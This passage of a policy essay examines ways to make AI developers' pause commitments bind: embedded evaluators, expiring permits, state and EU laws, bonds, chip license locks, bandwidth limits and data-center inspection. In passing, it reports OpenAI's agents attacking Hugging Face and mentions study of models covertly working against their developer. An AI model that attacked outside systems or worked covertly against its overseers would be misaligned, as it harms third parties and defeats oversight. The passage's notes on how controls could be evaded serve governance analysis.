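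Amodei's answer is partly to protect the American lead over China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei asked for three bills to restrain China by other means and argued that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Tighter controls on chips would give American developers more time. They would also give China less reason to agree to a slowdown, since the slowdown would be designed to keep it behind. The two governments have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

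Whether American promises apply could also depend on Chinese developers. If a Chinese company that METR lists as having published no safety framework came close to the frontier, Anthropic's appendix would let Anthropic carry on even if every American rival had become careful.

One way around this is to make only the later part of a pause conditional. American developers could slow down together for as long as their lead allowed, and extend the slowdown only if China joined. No company would have to fear its domestic rivals, and the country would risk only part of its lead. But the Chinese government could estimate when the Americans would have to resume, and might prefer to wait until then.

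## What could make the pause take effect without a fresh decision?

A developer that has promised to pause must still decide to do so when it has the most to gain from continuing. The snapback provision in the Iran nuclear deal avoided a similar problem by restoring sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Drafters of AI commitments could also arrange for a pause to start, or at least become hard to avoid, without anyone choosing it again. An outside body could declare that a model has met the trigger condition. Permission to train or release models could expire automatically. A developer that continued could lose a large deposit, or its chips could stop working.

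The table shows who could undo each of these arrangements and how long it would take. The times are rough estimates for a party that badly wants to continue.

| Device | If nobody acts after the trigger | Who could undo it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators under contract | Work continues | The company, by ending their access | Days |
| A company framework backed by law | The company must follow its framework | The company, by rewriting it | Days |
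| A permit that expires | Work must stop | The agency, by renewing on weak evidence, or the legislature | Days to months |
| A deposit lost on breach | Work continues, at a price | A court, or a government that repays the company | Days to years |
| Chip licenses that expire | The chips stop or slow down | Whoever holds the signing keys, or an owner who breaks the lock | Minutes with the keys, unknown without them |
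| Inspected data centers | Inspectors can see a breach but not stop it | The host government, by expelling them | A day |

### Evaluators inside the company

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's September pledge to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

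Evaluators used to see most models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally. The risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, says testing the final version could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Evaluators' access to the company matters even more for a trigger based on automated AI research, since most of the evidence is in internal records.

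Anthropic moved first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and was in early talks with other organizations. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the METR team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can remove non-public information from their reports, as it did in November, but METR may disclose the removal and whether the findings depended on the removed information.

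That is a reasonable compromise for judging risk, but it works less well for declaring that a trigger has been crossed. A rival that is supposed to stop because METR says so would want to see the evidence, and that same evidence may help the rival build a better model.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Altman also promised employee-like access in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, released the same month, included time to fix problems before publication. This is normal practice for software flaws, but a company could use that time to continue work that a finding should have stopped. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors.

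Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms for a six-week project. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It takes no payment, can report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A company may use its most capable research models only internally for months, so the public might learn nothing about the models most likely to cross a research trigger.

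Apollo has six people and four months to examine whether models could covertly work against OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's commitment.

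Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time (MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

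Gyges rejects the whole approach, including Anthropic's version, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside.

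METR's conduct since then counts against the strongest version of this charge. In November, METR published its view that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic said they had not. But Gyges is right about authority. Under the terms the assessors have described, they report what they find and the company decides what to do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes a similar point, warning that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

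A company could fix part of this by writing into its policy that an evaluator's finding triggers the promised response. It could still end the contract, but it would have to do so publicly, just as the evaluators were about to report, and outsiders would probably suspect it of avoiding the finding. A statute would be stronger. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to be one of five elements of a federal law, and under such a law a company could not dismiss them when their findings became inconvenient. The White House accord of September is voluntary, so it doesn't provide this protection. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but a board whose members the president can dismiss at will could change its position as quickly as he did.

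### Permission that runs out

Even an independent evaluator may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed the trigger. METR's estimate of the speedup in Anthropic's research ran from 1.3 to 3, which leaves it unclear whether the speedup passed a trigger of 2. That estimate would not start a pause that requires proof that the speedup is above 2. The work would stop, however, if the company needed a permit that lapsed unless the company showed that the speedup was below 2.

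Scholefield and colleagues contrast two views on the burden of proof: Luca Righetti wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". An expiring permit puts Miotti and Wasil's position into practice. A developer that drags out an argument about the evidence gains time under an ordinary if-then rule, but under an expiring permit it uses up the time left on its permit.

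Amodei's plan for federal regulation, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, does not go this far. It follows the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American air safety regulator. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a certain amount of computation for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter the model's release.

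Aircraft certification is stricter than the proposed power to block AI models. An airliner can't carry passengers until the regulator certifies it, whereas a model could be released unless the regulator blocked it. The slow pace of policymaking is a good argument for requiring approval before release, although this would also delay many safe models. Amodei wants protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, and these would be even more necessary if an agency could shut down a company by ignoring its application.

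The length of the permit matters as much as the test. At the ninefold yearly growth used earlier, a model line's effective computation grows threefold during a six-month permit. At the doubled rate it grows ninefold, so evidence that was sound at the start may be nearly worthless by the time the permit ends. A permit could expire before its end date if the model line reached a fixed amount of computation or a fixed gain in capability.

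The threat to let a permit expire is much more credible when the permit covers the next training run than when it covers a product already in use. If hospitals, banks and millions of office workers depend on a model, an agency will be under enormous pressure to renew its permit whatever the evidence. It will face less pressure over a model that has not been trained, because nobody depends on it yet.

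The MIRI agreement includes a small example of this idea. If waiting posed a security risk, its technical body could immediately tighten the limits on computation, chip clusters and research, and the new limits would apply for 30 days unless the agreement's council objected (MIRI Technical Governance Team). If the council couldn't agree, the stricter limits would therefore stay in place for the 30 days, though keeping them longer might still require a decision.

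No frontier developer works under an expiring permit today. If one did, the easiest way to avoid a pause would be to renew the permit on thin evidence, which an official could do quickly. A legislature could also extend every permit at once. Congress postponed its automatic spending cuts in 2013, and it would probably act at least as quickly to prevent a shutdown at the country's most valuable companies.

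### What the existing laws enforce

Several governments have already turned companies' safety frameworks into legal duties, but these duties are further from a binding if-then commitment than they might sound.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
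| Must a company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed the code |
| May it rewrite the framework? | Yes, if it publishes a material change and the reasons within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but it must send the change to the EU's AI Office, and the result must still satisfy the Act |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
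| Can the regulator stop a model? | No | No | Yes, by having it restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market |

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. So if a framework contained a clear rule to pause, a company that ignored it would break the law.

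But the company can change the rule before it triggers a pause. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026. Even if that promise had been part of the framework Anthropic published under the law, the company could have removed it by publishing the new text and its reasons within 30 days of the change. A developer whose model was about to cross a trigger could therefore loosen its framework, keep working, and tell the public almost a month later.

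New York's original bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the company's own policy. The governor and legislature dropped that prohibition and brought the act close to California's. Amodei groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation, which Anthropic supported because the risks were still too unclear in 2025 for anything more specific. That description is fair, because the laws tell the public what a company has promised and punish it for breaking a promise, but the company can avoid punishment by changing the promise first.

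The EU's code of practice comes closest to a legal if-then commitment. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They define "acceptable" themselves, but the AI Office can challenge the definition because the AI Act requires them to assess and reduce these risks whether or not they have signed. A company can't escape that duty by rewriting its framework. The main gap is internal use, because the Act regulates models on the EU market. A company might use a model for research in California for a long time before selling anything built on it in Europe.

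A court would also have little to enforce in most companies' frameworks. The texts tend to say that the company "may consider" pausing, or will do so "as appropriate", so a company that considers pausing and decides against it has complied.

Legislators could make the American laws much more useful by amending them so that a company could tighten its framework immediately but would have to wait six months for any loosening to take effect. A developer could still abandon its promise, but it would have to start the process before it knew whether its next model would cross the trigger, and everyone else would have six months' warning. A company that expected to want to loosen its framework later would then avoid writing a clear promise, so legislators would also have to specify what a framework must contain.

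### How large a deposit would have to be

Fines can make a breach expensive. So can a bond, a sum that a company deposits when it signs and loses if it carries on past the trigger. Unlike a fine, a bond doesn't have to be collected afterward. The two-developer game gives an idea of the amounts.

The payoffs are the same as before: 3 a period for pausing together, 1 for racing together, and 5 for racing alone, which rises to 21 at the trigger. If each unit is worth $10 billion and the developer values each period at 80 percent of the one before it, keeping the promise is worth $150 billion in total.

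| Situation | Value of breaking the promise | Smallest deposit that deters it |
|---|---|---|
| At signing | $90 billion | None |
| At the trigger, if the rival can answer by racing | $250 billion | $100 billion |
| At the trigger, if one period alone brings a permanent lead | $1,050 billion | $900 billion |

At signing, the threat of a race is enough to deter a breach, and a bond looks like a waste of money. At the trigger, the gain from racing alone is about four times as large, and the company would need $100 billion on deposit, more than Anthropic raised in its record share offering. If the company sees only an even chance that anyone will prove the breach, the deposit must double. In the last row, the bond is six times what the company is worth if it keeps its word, so it could not raise the money even by pledging everything it owns.

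The figures are invented, but they show how small the legal penalties are by comparison. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.001 percent of the $100 billion deposit in the second row. Under the EU's rules, a company with a yearly turnover of $100 billion would risk a fine of up to $3 billion, which is serious but still only 3 percent of that deposit.

Shares would work better than cash because their value rises with the prize. The company could give a trustee the right to a fixed portion of its shares if the company breaches. In the second row, losing 40 percent of the company would leave the owners with less than they would have by complying. In the third, they would have to lose about 86 percent. Investors would hate such a clause, but a company could sign it without having $900 billion in cash.

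Whoever declares a breach should not receive the money or shares. If they went to rivals, the rivals would have a strong reason to claim breaches that hadn't happened.

Ordinary liability for harm is weaker than either kind of bond. A court can't make a company pay more than it has, and the damage from the worst outcomes would be many times any company's assets. If the developer lost control of its AI, there might be no court to sue in. Making the developer liable for the breach itself, even if no harm follows, would let a court act before a catastrophe, but the court still couldn't collect more than the company has.

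The company could still pay any of these penalties and continue. It could also dispute the breach in court, which might take years, and finish the model in the meantime. Its fastest way out is through its own government. A president who wanted the country to have the capability first could promise to reimburse the company, and the deposit would immediately stop deterring it. Governments are even harder to bind with money, because no neutral bank can hold a sum large enough to matter to the United States or China and be safe from both.

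### Chips that need permission

A physical limit can work even if the developer doesn't care about the penalty. In the most direct version, each AI chip needs a license that expires. The chip's maker builds in a key for checking signatures, and an authority issues a signed message that lets one particular chip run until a certain date or for a certain number of operations. When that allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new message, so the pause begins if the authority does nothing.

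Who must sign each renewal therefore matters a great deal. If both the American and Chinese governments had to approve it, either could start a pause by withholding its signature, but ending the pause would take both. If one signature were enough, either government could keep all the chips running. A joint license would also need to cover chips in both countries, or each government would be tempted to switch off only the other's.

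A lock built into the chips has to withstand an owner who wants to break it. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's draft treaty, described chip-based controls as something like the gold standard but said they had "major security problems". The owners may be states that have physical possession of the chips and excellent laboratories. An engineer who finds a flaw that unlocks one chip may be able to unlock every chip of the same design. No one can say with confidence how long a determined government would need to break the lock.

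A license that simply stops a chip is also too blunt, because it would shut down hospitals' AI systems along with a dangerous training run. Scher discussed a cruder method that separates the two by limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. To train a large model, groups of perhaps 64 chips each process different data and then exchange corrections to the model. Answering users' questions requires far less traffic between groups.

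Suppose a model has a trillion adjustable numbers and each correction takes two bytes, so each exchange involves 2 terabytes. Over a connection limited to one gigabit a second, one exchange would take almost four and a half hours, and a training run with 100,000 exchanges would take about 50 years. The same connection could easily carry the text that the chips produce for users.

Developers are working on ways to train with less communication, which would weaken the limit. If the groups exchanged corrections only once every 500 steps, the 50 years would shrink to about 37 days. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, also poses a problem because much of the computing goes into producing the attempts and looks like ordinary use. The limit would have to become stricter as methods improved. If inspectors weren't watching, the data center's owner could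 also remove the limit by laying new cables, perhaps within days.

### Watching the data centers

Inspectors can help others discover a breach sooner, though they can't stop it, and quick detection makes almost every other mechanism work better. Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Scher noted that one H100, a common AI chip, uses about as much as an average home, so a center with 50,000 of them uses as much as a sizable town. MIRI's agreement would have members move their chips into monitored clusters and would allow inspections within 24 hours when somebody raised a credible concern.

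Small sites are much harder to find. The draft treaty would cover clusters as small as the equivalent of eight H100s, which cost $200,000 to $300,000. Governments would depend largely on owners to report these clusters honestly and on employees to expose owners who did not. Scher was confident about finding the big data centers but unsure about the smaller ones.

Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. For example, the owner could record its work in enough detail for someone else to repeat samples of it and compare the results. If 1 percent of the recorded work were false, repeating 300 randomly chosen pieces would expose at least one false piece about 95 percent of the time. The inspectors would need computers that both sides trusted, and the method would not cover chips that the owner never declared.

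Research on better algorithms leaves even fewer traces, since it needs far less equipment than a large training run. Scher called verifying a ban on it one of the plan's weak points. MIRI's agreement relies on interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers, and auditors placed inside selected organizations. These auditors would closely resemble the evaluators now at Anthropic and OpenAI.

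A host government could expel all the inspectors in a day. That would alert the other members, who could respond before the government had trained anything new. But if it already had a dangerous model, the chips it needed to run that model would be in its own territory, with nobody watching them.

### Why the hardware has to come first

A legislature can pass a permit law in a month if it is frightened enough, but it can't install locks in chips that have already left the factory. In August 2025 Scher counted three major papers on verifying how AI chips are used, including one of his own, and said the research was at an early stage. Almost a year later, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were still asking for verification tools.

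New chips are the easier part. Scher estimates that about three factories make all the main processors, so an agency could record every chip as it left the factory. But a new design usually takes years to go from plan to mass production. Suppose governments ordered locks in January 2027 and the first locked chips appeared two years later. If the world's AI computing capacity then tripled each year, locked chips would make up two-thirds of it by 2030 and eight-ninths by 2031.

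Despite this seemingly rapid progress, the unlocked chips would still exist. Until they wore out, they would have as much computing capacity as the whole world had when the first locked chip was sold. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the old chips could do nine times as much two years after the locks arrived. Governments would have to find these chips, and each year of delay in introducing locks would leave more to find. MIRI's team is right that chips eventually break down or become obsolete, but better algorithms could keep old ones dangerous for longer than their owners would otherwise want them.

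Locks ordered now would come too late for the trigger that Anthropic declared met in November, but they might be ready for later ones. Because they take years, they are the strongest practical argument for acting before a trigger is met. Some of the other work is much quicker, and governments could begin registering new chips, inspecting large data centers and testing bandwidth limits on real equipment without first agreeing on where to set the trigger, or even on whether they will ever want a pause.
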